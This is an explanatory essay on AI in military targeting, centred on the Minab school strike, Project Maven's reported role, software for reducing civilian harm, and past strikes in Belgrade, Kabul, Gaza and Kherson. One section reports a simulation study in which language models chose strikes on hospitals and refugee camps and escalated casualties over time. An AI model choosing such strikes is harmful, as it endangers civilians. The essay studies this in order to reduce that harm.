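The fence went up before Project Maven began in 2017, so AI did not cause the original failure to record the change. But software might have repeated the mistake, failed to catch it, or led people to stop checking for it.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that people made an error that AI would probably have avoided. His sources, who include former military officials, say the base would have been on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers reviewed. People would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare images of the site over time. It is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti adds that the military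 mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, so it is less likely to have used AI to re-examine an old, fixed one.

An analyst had recognised the school in 2019, though this became public only after Albergotti wrote, and the finding never reached the target database. Software could probably have spotted a new fence, a new entrance and a painted sports field, but its finding would have been no more useful in the same disconnected system. A language model asked to summarise the official file would presumably have repeated that the building was military. Some targeting experts propose automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. These could help, provided that commanders could not bypass the alerts as easily as they bypassed the ones they already had.

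Lawfare, a website on law and national security, considers the argument about AI a distraction. It blames a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, which would be dangerous with or without new software. An air strike in 1999, during the Kosovo war, is a good precedent for this view. The CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because its maps were old. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff had too much to do.

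Lawfare's explanation fits the known facts best because it accounts for the stale entry, the disconnected systems and the missing check. But calling the strike a "process" failure can make it sound as though nobody decided anything. If CNN's sources are right, the process included a warning to senior commanders to check the data, and they chose to go ahead without doing so.

Bloomberg's September report gave AI a larger role. According to Erfan's summary, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further than this evidence supports.

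The reported failure is a less familiar kind of automation bias than the one in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, where people accepted a machine's bad advice. Staff may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that somebody or something had checked. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies, so the staff may have been relying on a check that Maven did not perform in February.

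This is hard to reconcile fully with CNN's account, in which the databases did produce warnings. The published accounts do not establish whether Maven displayed those warnings. If it did, the main failure lay with the people who dismissed them, but if it drew on the databases without showing the warnings, its design contributed to the failure.

Staff cuts probably removed another chance to catch the error. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Erfan, and no civilian harm official reviewed the site before the strike. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that cuts there stopped its work updating no-strike lists, which staff already knew were out of date. But the database entry had been wrong for years before the cuts, including when that office was fully staffed. A larger team would have had a better chance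 of finding the school, though nobody can say how much better.

Little else is known about Maven's part. In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They said Claude, the language model then used with Maven, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. This was a preliminary view, given six months before Bloomberg's report. There is no public evidence that Maven proposed the Minab compound as a target, raised its priority or recommended Tomahawks. A base that had been on file for years could have reached the strike plan without any of those steps.

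### An investigation without a published report

The US military normally assesses a strike in three phases. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. Cohen reports that these were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had struck the school. In the third, DIA analysts usually study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this phase, which sources told Cohen was unprecedented for such a notable strike.

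A US official told CNN that the Pentagon wanted an independent inquiry to replace the third phase because the agencies that would normally carry out the assessment might have contributed to the mistake. That is a reasonable concern about the DIA, which supplied the wrong label. But one of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have gone ahead at once, and that the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

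The independent inquiry was led by a general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named. Lawmakers say the general submitted a report in April. Central Command, whose own officers had created the coordinates, then kept it for further examination. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. Cohen's sources said the command had also restricted interviews with service members to a handful of officers. This could have affected later strikes, because US commanders were still attacking Iran and might have learned from the mistakes.

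Admiral Cooper came closer to an admission than any other senior officer has when he testified to the House Armed Services Committee on 19 May. He said that one of 39 reported incidents his staff had reviewed, the one in Minab, "correlated with a US strike" "on the girl's school that is an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guards] base". AP places the school within the compound's outer walls, but Cooper's description left out the fence that separated it from the base. When Representative Adam Smith asked him to confirm US responsibility, he said only that the investigation was still under way. He told Representative Sara Jacobs, who had asked about the preliminary inquiry, that the fuller investigation was nearly finished.

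Members of Congress from both parties have pressed for more information. In March, over 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes on Iran and asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack on the school as a possible war crime. On 13 July, about two dozen Democratic senators publicly demanded an unclassified account of what had happened, what had gone wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a repetition (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

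Hegseth said in June that the Pentagon would release the report "when the appropriate time is right". In July Trump accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report. He also suggested, without evidence, that imagery of the missile fragments might be "AI generated". By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

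When Airwars last updated its record, on 8 October, the official US position was still "under investigation", and US forces had conceded no deaths or injuries. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report since then. As of early December 2026, more than nine months after the strike, there is no public record of anyone being disciplined for it.

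## Can the same technology be used to spare civilians?

Software can look for the kinds of clues that might have saved the school in Minab, such as a new fence, a website or children in a courtyard. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study for CNA, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) observed that the debate about military AI had mostly been about how to stop it from being indiscriminate. They asked instead how armed forces could use it to protect people.

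CNA's researchers began by studying how civilians come to harm. They analysed more than 2,000 incidents from 20 years of operations, and CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* reports that every incident followed at least one of 12 pathways. In one that Lewis and Ilachinski describe, troops fail to notice civilians in the area of fire, partly because their tactics guard only against hitting their own side. Starting with the causes of harm is sensible, because software that spots people in a street will not correct a wrong entry in a database. CNA adds that many of the techniques already exist in other fields, and that none will eliminate the risk.

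### Old and conflicting records

Besides warning that a database entry is old, software can line up satellite images from different dates, mark the differences and compare them with the entry. If the entry describes a barracks but the latest image shows a sports field and a new gate, the software refers the target to an analyst.

Software that checks planned targets for civilian sites can be useful even if most of its warnings are false. In an invented example, 5 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian sites. The software flags four of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 995, so analysts must check about 104 targets to find four errors. At an hour per target, 20 analysts would finish in a little over five hours. A false alarm takes up an hour of an analyst's time, whereas software that wrongly marks a man as a militant may get him killed. But with about 25 false alarms for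 every real error, analysts may stop checking the warnings properly, and the software still misses the fifth civilian site.

The US military moved in this direction after Minab. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven on dozens of upgrades to the Maven Smart System. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and contradictions, and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public sources and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

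Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases. If it flags a school that a database lists as a barracks, staff can drop the school from the current plan, but the entry stays wrong until someone responsible for the database changes it. Another command could select the same building a year later. In much the same way, the 2019 finding about the Minab school did not reach the target database because it was in a system with no connection to it.

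Letting software rewrite the database by itself would be risky, because its mistakes would spread to every user and an enemy could protect its barracks by labelling them as schools on public maps. It would be safer to give the agency that maintains the database a deadline, say 48 hours, to accept or reject each correction, and to bar commanders from striking the site in the meantime. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced such a rule.

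### Public maps and websites

Software can cross-check a target against another set of data by listing every place in it within a chosen radius of the target's coordinates. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir's version, the Collateral Concern Check Framework, which always searches the no-strike list. Because that list can be out of date, Palantir sees potential for adding phone locations, aid groups' reports, and photographs and videos from social media. Much of this material is in documents and pictures, so AI first has to extract what each place is and where it is. Lewis and Ilachinski had already discussed crowdsourcing, citing Ushahidi, a platform that people used to track events after Haiti's 2010 earthquake and during the Syrian revolution.

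In Minab, plenty of information would have been available for a check of this kind, because the school had been online for years. The right response to a match depends on its distance from the target. If a school is 80 metres away, a smaller warhead or a night attack may protect the pupils, but if it is at the target's coordinates, the target itself is probably wrong.

A search with a 100-metre radius would miss a hospital 150 metres away. A 200-metre radius would find it, but the search would cover four times the area and, in a dense city, return roughly four times as many places for staff to consider. A search that returns nothing is weak evidence that there are no civilian sites nearby, since a village school may have no website.

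### People near the target

The kind of software that finds tanks in drone video can also find people. Esteban Burgos-Herrera, a Palantir engineer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such software can track civilians who are in an area only briefly, whom staff might otherwise miss. Staff confirm or reject each detection before it counts in the check for collateral damage. The software may not be able to tell a civilian from a fighter, but it can count everyone, and staff can assume that unidentified people are civilians.

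Someone may walk into an empty street while a bomb is falling towards it. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person covers 42 metres during a 30-second fall. The software therefore has to keep monitoring the street after the bomb is released, and the crew needs a weapon they can divert in flight.

Cameras cannot count people indoors, where most of the civilians killed in Mosul and Raqqa died. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites Lewis and Ilachinski's suggestion that AI could tell planners more about civilians' "patterns of life", meaning their daily routines. Phone signals are one possible source:

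people present ≈ phones detected ÷ share of people who carry a phone

If 60 per cent of people in a district carry phones, a planner who detects ten phones in a building would estimate that about 17 people are inside. But in a primary school, those ten phones might belong to ten teachers with 200 pupils, and the estimate would be 193 people too low. A count of zero may mean only that the network is down. Planners need to combine phone signals with the building's use and the time of day, and to treat the result as a range. A wrong entry in the database would spoil this estimate too, because a planner who thinks the building is a barracks would not think to add the children.

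Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, suggests using AI to predict damage to essential infrastructure. A model could account for local terrain and building materials, which affect whether a wall stops a blast or collapses.

### Emblems and water containers

In August 2021 the US military watched an aid worker in Kabul load water containers into his car and mistook them for explosives. A US drone strike then killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. In November 2023 an Israeli missile hit a car in southern Lebanon after the family in it had loaded it with jugs of water. The strike killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters.

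Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* suggests that software may have selected both cars because it had learned to detect car bombs being prepared. This is speculation because, by the article's own account, nobody can know how the targets were selected. People can make the same mistake without software. According to Marguiles, the US Air Force's inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the Kabul strike.

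Just Security proposes that armed forces train their targeting software to recognise the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, the protective emblems of the Geneva Conventions, as well as the markings of the UN and aid groups. These symbols appear to be missing from military training data, or the software treats them as background noise. If the software doesn't recognise them, an aid operation can look rather like a military one, because its staff travel in convoys of armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups.

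The Pentagon does not specifically require targeting software to recognise aid workers. Under a proposed pass-or-fail test, software would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. Before using a system, regional commanders would also have to certify that it had been validated for the aid groups and civilian conditions in their area.

The proposal is practical, but a convincing test needs many images. If software makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. That is 1 per cent after 300 trials and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. The images would also need to include dust, darkness and awkward angles, and a thermal camera may not show a painted cross. Enemies may misuse the emblems, a risk acknowledged in the article, but this is a weak objection to the test because a person could still investigate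 an ambulance that seemed to be carrying rockets.

Emblem recognition would probably not have helped in Kabul, Lebanon or Minab, since there is no indication that either car or the school displayed a protected emblem. It is more relevant to the marked World Central Kitchen convoy that Israel struck in April 2024, provided the software had also been trained to recognize the charity's logo. To prevent another strike like the one in Kabul, testers would have to check whether software can distinguish a man loading water from a man loading a bomb, and whether it reports low confidence when the video is too poor to tell.

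### Language models that choose targets

Language models could in principle help spare civilians. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) argues that their breadth could fill gaps in human thinking that lead to civilian harm, provided they supplement analysts rather than replace them. A model might, for example, list reasons why a supposed barracks could be a school. But armed forces also want language models to propose plans, and a model used that way needs to propose only lawful ones.

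*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models in 90 simulated air conflicts. In each simulation, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The menu included five military targets, five dual-use targets that also serve civilians, such as railway stations, and five civilian targets, such as refugee camps. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty figure based on three real attacks. The figure was 30 for a railway station, 86 for a refugee camp and 210 for a hospital.

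| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one such strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty figure per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty figure per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

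The casualty averages cover only strikes on dual-use and civilian targets. With 30 simulations per model, the difference in civilian strikes between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is statistically significant, but GPT-4o does not differ significantly from either. The setting (the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East) made no significant difference to the number of civilian strikes.

With six countries taking three actions per turn over 14 turns, each simulation has up to 252 choices. Random selection would produce 42 strikes on civilian targets, so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided them. But hospitals and refugee camps were clearly labelled in the menu, and a planner who obeys the law should choose none of them. Across all three models, the average casualty figure rose by about two-thirds between the early and late turns. This is more worrying for anyone who wants to approve a model after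 asking it a few questions, because a test of single answers would miss the rise.

Drinkall does not present the results as a forecast of real use. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and there were no human players for comparison. The models, now well out of date, acted for whole countries, without an officer or lawyer to reject their choices. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests leading commercial models in stressful military scenarios for blind spots about international law.

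The benchmark can help a military compare models before buying one, a choice Drinkall describes as being between legal and moral risks. It does not test whether a model can recognise a civilian site, because every label on the menu was correct. A model with a perfect score could still have approved the strike in Minab, where the file listed the school as military.

### Who has to act on a warning

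The benefit of a warning system depends on what people do with its warnings:

share of errors prevented = share of errors flagged × share of flagged errors that staff correct

If software flags 80 per cent of wrong targets and staff correct a quarter of those, 20 per cent of the errors are prevented. Better software that flagged 95 per cent would raise this to only about 24 per cent. If staff instead corrected 90 per cent of the errors that the original software flags, the figure would be 72 per cent. Where commanders are as willing to bypass alerts as they reportedly were before Minab, a new rule on how to handle alerts may therefore save more people than better software.

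Users of Palantir's check choose the radius, the sources beyond the no-strike list and how many times to run it, so a commander in a hurry can set it up to find very little. A stricter version would block a flagged target until a named officer had reviewed the evidence and recorded a reason for going ahead. Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, argues that grave civilian harm should also trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account, which nothing now requires.

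A 2019 strike in Syria shows how much depends on what people do with a detection. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, a farm worker called Barakat, said the three men inside were on their way home from an olive press. His two friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the same detection could have prompted someone to ask who was in it.

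People can also act on concern for civilians without any software. Houston Cantwell, a retired US general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was flying over an Afghan town in 2010 while fighters there shot at an American convoy. He could lawfully have bombed the fighters' positions, but he and his wingman held back because there were houses around them. He had time to wait because the convoy was not taking losses. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the positions.

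Most of the staff in Washington who might have pressed for such caution are gone. The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Their judgement was informed, but they had no results to measure.

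### Where the saved time goes

Twenty people working 12-hour shifts have 240 hours a day, enough to prepare 60 targets at four hours each. If software cut preparation to one hour per target, they could prepare 240 targets a day, or they could stay at 60 and spend three more hours checking each one. If they prepared more targets, the additional strikes could cancel out any reduction in civilian harm per strike.

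Commanders have mostly used the technology to pursue more targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Feldstein says that current systems are mainly meant to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Harper reports that when Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, praised Maven in September, he cited the number of targets struck in Iran and called the result "magic on the battlefield".

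Deptula, the retired general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign, supports the protective tools but sees a downside to excessive caution. He says that in 2015 planners sometimes waited more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria, because some strikes required complete certainty that they would harm no civilians. Better information could shorten that wait safely. But it could also lead commanders to approve strikes they would previously have refused, so total harm to civilians might rise even if the information was right about most buildings.

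Deptula would not use such tools in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He argues that the main targets would be infrastructure and commanders in deep bunkers, far from civilians. The bunkers may be far from civilians, but people work at and live near ports, railways and power stations. A defence official told the same magazine that relying on speed puts civilians at much higher risk. Automatic checks could help most in large campaigns, which leave the least time for manual checks.

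Militaries may also adapt a protective tool for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, point out that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that its users later adapted it for targeting. Phone data collected to count families could similarly help officers find a person to kill, as it did in Gaza. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a change should trigger a new legal review. They also say that developers rarely build safeguards for collateral damage estimates into these systems, and doubt whether this is technically possible. Their doubt is reasonable for proportionality, which requires a judgement about military advantage, but less persuasive for a simple block on striking any target whose records conflict.

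### No published reduction in harm

No armed force appears to have published a measured reduction in civilian harm from any of these tools. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the Pentagon's total for 2025, which leaves out the people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. An annual total cannot show whether a warning saved anyone, because the total also depends on how many strikes there were and where.

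Armed forces could publish more useful numbers without naming targets. They could report how many targets the software flagged, how many of them staff checked, and how many they removed as civilian. A high removal rate would be evidence that the tool was preventing mistakes, though it would also show how inaccurate the original list had been.

They could also run the software on past strikes, using only the information available on the day of each strike. They could start with the 2,000 incidents that CNA studied and add a similar number of strikes that harmed no civilians, to count false alarms. The incidents should include some that the developers have never seen. Minab alone would be a poor test, because engineers changed Maven with that failure in mind.

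## Why can a precise strike draw more scrutiny than an inaccurate one?

The argument that precision exposes harm, because an accurate hit is hard to pass off as a stray, has three steps:

1. A precise hit shows where the attacker aimed.
2. Better sensors increase what the attacker could have known about that place before firing.
3. Cameras, data links and target files leave a record that outsiders may later obtain.

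Records can become public unexpectedly. Journalists could compare Israel's public claims about dead fighters with a classified database only because intelligence staff had kept one.

Public expectations also increase scrutiny. Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, told Congress that precise weapons had "created the impression that sensitive sites can be safe" in a war zone. In past wars, he said, nobody doubted that hospitals and schools would be in danger when an air force attacked a city. Armed forces helped create this impression. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Casualties, Drones, Airstrikes and the Perils of Policy* defends the bombing in Syria as exceptionally discriminate, but partly blames hostile coverage of civilian deaths on the military's overselling of precision.

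### From the crater to the aim point

Suppose a bomb lands within 15 metres of the centre of a block of flats, and a military command post stands 60 metres away. The crew may have aimed at the flats, or they may have aimed at the command post and missed. An investigator can compare how likely the hit would be in each case:

likelihood ratio = P(hit on the flats if the crew aimed at the flats) ÷ P(hit on the flats if the crew aimed at the command post)

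With the same bell curve as before, the top probability is 1 − 0.5^((15/CEP)²). The bottom probability is the share of the curve inside a 15-metre circle centred 60 metres from the aim point, which has to be calculated numerically.

| Weapon | Hits the flats if aimed at them | Hits the flats if aimed at the command post | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEP of 60 m | 4.2% | 2.2% | about 2 |
| CEP of 10 m, guidance never fails | 79% | 0.000003% | about 28 million |
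| CEP of 10 m, but 2% lose guidance and scatter with a CEP of 60 m | 77% | 0.043% | about 1,800 |

A hit by the inaccurate weapon barely helps to decide between the two explanations. The figure of 28 million is unrealistic because some guided weapons malfunction. In the last row, nearly all the accidental hits on the flats come from the 2 per cent of weapons that lose guidance, so reliability matters more than accuracy. Halving the CEP to 5 metres would raise the ratio only to about 2,300.

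The odds that the crew aimed at the flats also depend on what the investigator believed beforehand, so a ratio of 1,800 does not make them 1,800 to 1. An investigator who started at 100 to 1 against would end at 18 to 1 in favour, or about 95 per cent. With the inaccurate weapon, the same investigator would still put the odds at about 50 to 1 against.

A second hit on the same block would multiply the ratio by another 1,800 if the two weapons failed independently. Their failures might be linked, since jamming could send both off course, but jamming would hardly explain hits on several separate buildings, as in Minab.

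The calculation concerns only the aim point. The attacker may have wanted to kill the residents, or may have known about them and accepted their deaths to reach someone inside. Staff may have mistaken the flats for a command post, or entered the wrong coordinates. The crater would look the same in all these cases, although blame differs greatly between them.

A strike that hits its intended target can still be disputed. In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade while technicians and other staff were working there. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* says there was no doubt that NATO had hit its intended target. The dispute was about whether a television station was a lawful target.

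### Better information and the duty to check

Feasible precautions depend on the information reasonably available, so the legal standard rises as technology improves. A bomber crew over a blacked-out city in 1943 had no way to learn who was inside a building. A drone crew that watches a house for half an hour can count the people going in, and an analyst can look up the address online. It is hard to justify skipping a check that takes a few minutes and puts the attacker at little disadvantage.

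It is less clear whose information counts. Officials in a ministry may know that a building is a clinic when the officer approving the strike does not. Lawyers generally judge commanders on what they knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. If an armed force's offices rarely share information, the force as a whole may have had every fact it needed even though each individual has an excuse.

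Commanders could also be tempted to collect less information if their duty depends on what is available. The duty to verify the target limits this, because it requires them to look for information as well as consider what they already have. A commander who has a drone overhead and declines to use it has not met that duty.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state that owns precision-guided weapons must use them. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons as well as targets. On one reading, a force that has guided bombs must use them in cities. Guidance is a significant precaution because it can make misses that reach the flats across the road hundreds of times rarer.

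Opponents argue that no treaty sets such a general rule, and that one would punish states for buying better weapons. Guided bombs are also in limited supply, so a commander may need to save some for more dangerous targets later. An unguided bomb may be adequate against an artillery battery in a desert.

The most convincing position, between the two, is that commanders have no blanket duty to use guided bombs but need a good military reason to choose an unguided one in a crowded street when a guided one is available. Israeli officers described saving money on strikes against junior militants, which would be a weak reason. Even a strict duty to use guided bombs would not protect people in a building misidentified as a target.

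### The embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999 an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target, a Yugoslav arms procurement office, was about 300 metres away. The Conversation's *Precision missiles will not stop civilian deaths* says that guidance kits bring such bombs within 10 to 30 metres of their targets. Even with a circular error probable (CEP) of 30 metres, meaning that half of the bombs land within that distance, the chance of a working bomb landing 300 metres off would be 0.5^100, which is effectively zero. Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, told the Chinese government on behalf of the United States, "Our weapons hit the target they were aimed at."

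Thomas Pickering, the US under secretary of state, also explained how the embassy had become the aim point. The CIA had the procurement office's street address but not its coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated the position by comparing house numbers on parallel streets, which only works if the streets follow the same numbering, and these did not. Other staff then checked the coordinates against a database, but analysts had entered the same wrong location there, so the check could not catch the error.

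The embassy's correct address was in the phone book, and many American officials knew it, but the military databases still placed the embassy about four miles away. One CIA officer suspected the building was the wrong one and telephoned a colleague in Naples three days before the attack. On the day of the attack, he learned that the target was on that night's list. By the time he reached another officer in Naples, the bomber was on its way.

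China did not believe this was an error. The Independent reported that state television broadcast a 15-minute rebuttal of Pickering's account and that the foreign ministry called the explanations unconvincing. The bombs' accuracy made it obvious where the Americans had aimed, so it was tempting to infer that they had known what was there. Supporters of the exposure argument rarely mention this side effect of precision.

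The consequences were unusually large. President Clinton apologised, and Pickering delivered the official explanation within six weeks. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000) reports that the United States paid $4.5 million to the families of the three people killed and to the 27 injured, and agreed to seek $28 million for the damage to Chinese property. The Independent reported that the CIA dismissed one officer, reprimanded six managers and commended the officer who had tried to raise the alarm. But China could put far more pressure on Washington than most victims of air strikes can, and that probably contributed as much to the payments and disciplinary action as the accuracy of the bombs did.

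### A white car in Kabul

The US military said it had tracked one white Toyota through Kabul for hours before destroying it on 29 August 2021. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, called it a "righteous strike". Because the military was sure which car it had hit, journalists had a specific vehicle and driver to investigate.

The New York Times retraced the journey of the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and obtained security-camera footage from the office of the American aid group that employed him. The footage showed him filling the water containers that the military had mistaken for explosives. The newspaper published its findings on 10 September, and a week later the Pentagon admitted that all the dead were civilians.

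The US Air Force's inspector general found that the drone's own video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but said that a viewer would have to be looking for the child to notice. Investigators can slow the footage down and replay it, and they know how the attack ended. A recording can therefore make a mistake look more obvious than it was to the crew.

Under scrutiny, the Pentagon explained the strike, accepted responsibility, apologised and promised payments to the family. But the inspector general found no violation of the law, and in December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

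### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three vehicles belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen on a coast road in Gaza, killing seven people. The strikes came about two minutes apart, and after each of the first two, survivors moved to the next vehicle. Three separate hits on moving cars could hardly have been aiming errors, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu accepted Israeli responsibility the next day.

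The most detailed public account comes from Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, whom the Australian government asked to examine Israel's response. He watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video, according to his report, DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024). The report describes how an officer saw a gunman on one of the aid trucks and wrongly concluded that Hamas had hijacked the convoy. A drone operator then mistakenly thought he saw a charity worker put a gun into a car.

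The charity had given other parts of the Israeli military details of its route and vehicles, along with staff photographs. This information could have prevented the attack, but it had not reached the brigade that ordered the strikes. The charity's logos were on the roofs of the vehicles, but according to the Israeli inquiry the drone operators could not see them in the dark. Software trained to recognise the logo would probably have had the same difficulty with that video.

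Binskin concluded that the attack was not knowingly directed at the charity. He attributed one death to the original misidentification and the other six to a breach of procedure, in which the officers did not identify the occupants again before firing at the second and third cars. That distinction depends on the timing of each strike, which would have been much harder to reconstruct from wreckage alone.

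The footage Binskin watched had no sound. Declassified Australia's *EVIDENCE WITHHELD IN ISRAELI KILLINGS OF AID WORKERS* (2024) reports that Israel had the audio but did not give it to Australia, and that the charity's founder, José Andrés, had called for its release. The footage is evidence of what the crew could see, but hearing what they said to each other would make it easier to test claims about what they believed. The public has had to rely on Binskin's description of the footage.

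Within four days of the attack, the Israeli army had dismissed two officers from their posts and formally reprimanded three more senior ones. More than two years later, in August 2026, the IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) announced that there would be no criminal investigation, citing the sequence of suspicious signs and the circumstances of the operation. The announcement mentions that the cars left their agreed route by driving south, but Binskin had found that this played no part because the officers had decided to strike before the cars turned.

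World Central Kitchen (2026) rejected the announcement and wants an independent commission to investigate. It says the military had "full visual clarity" on the marked vehicles, which contradicts the finding about the logos. Releasing the original footage could settle much of that disagreement. The foreign ministries of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom called the decision "shameful" in DFAT's *Israel closing the investigation into strikes on World Central Kitchen convoy*. These seven deaths, among tens of thousands in Gaza, received this much attention partly because six of the dead were foreigners whose governments could demand answers.

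### Drone videos from Kherson

Russian drone crews have supplied much of the evidence against their units. Since July 2024, they have attacked civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, mostly with small commercial drones adapted to drop explosives. Telegram channels linked to those units have published hundreds of videos from the drones' cameras. In *They are hunting us* (2025), the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, a UN body, examined more than 300 of these videos and established where 124 were filmed. It also interviewed 91 people, including some of the victims in the footage.

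These videos give better evidence than a crater can of what the operator saw and intended. In one, a drone follows a man along a street before dropping its explosive. He told the commission that he had hidden under a tree and jumped aside when the drone stopped above him. The explosive wounded him in the leg. Most of the attacks took place in daylight, and "any transport" in a marked zone was declared a target in captions. The commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the scenes of the attacks it investigated. It concluded that the operators could see that their victims were civilians and meant to hit them.

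The commission found that Russian forces had committed war crimes and the crime against humanity of murder. It named military formations and identified some of their commanders. In its next report, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) extended its findings to more than 300 kilometres of the river bank and added the crime of forcible transfer, because the attacks had driven thousands of people from their homes.

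The videos are a poor guide to how often drones hit civilians, because the channels chose what to post. They also don't provide a balanced record of both armies. The commission could not corroborate Russian allegations about Ukrainian drone attacks because Russia did not cooperate or allow access.

Connecting a video to a unit is also easier than finding the person at the controls. IWPR's *Any Male is a Target* reports that Kherson investigators had opened 3,339 criminal cases over drone attacks but won only one conviction. In June 2025 a Ukrainian court sentenced Stepan Suminin, a Russian corporal, to 12 years in his absence for dropping a grenade that wounded a villager. The main evidence of intent was private messages to his brother, in which he described the attack and said that "any male person is a target". Prosecutors have since named ten more Russian servicemen as suspects, according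 to Golos Sokal's *Ten Russian servicemen identified over drone attacks on civilians in Kherson region*.

In Kherson, publishing footage of the attacks was part of the campaign, because it frightened people into leaving. The exposure argument usually assumes that attackers would rather keep such footage private. When the commission released its paper in May 2025, it knew of no step by Russia to stop the attacks or the videos. The Conversation notes that British governments have faced public scrutiny over civilian deaths in a way that Vladimir Putin has not.

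Elections do not guarantee restraint either. The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* acknowledges that Israel, a democracy, has caused immense harm to civilians with precision weapons in Gaza. The essay also argues that Saudi and Emirati aircraft kept more closely to military targets in Syria, where they operated under American control, than in their own war in Yemen. Good evidence has more effect when someone with power over the attacker wants to act on it.

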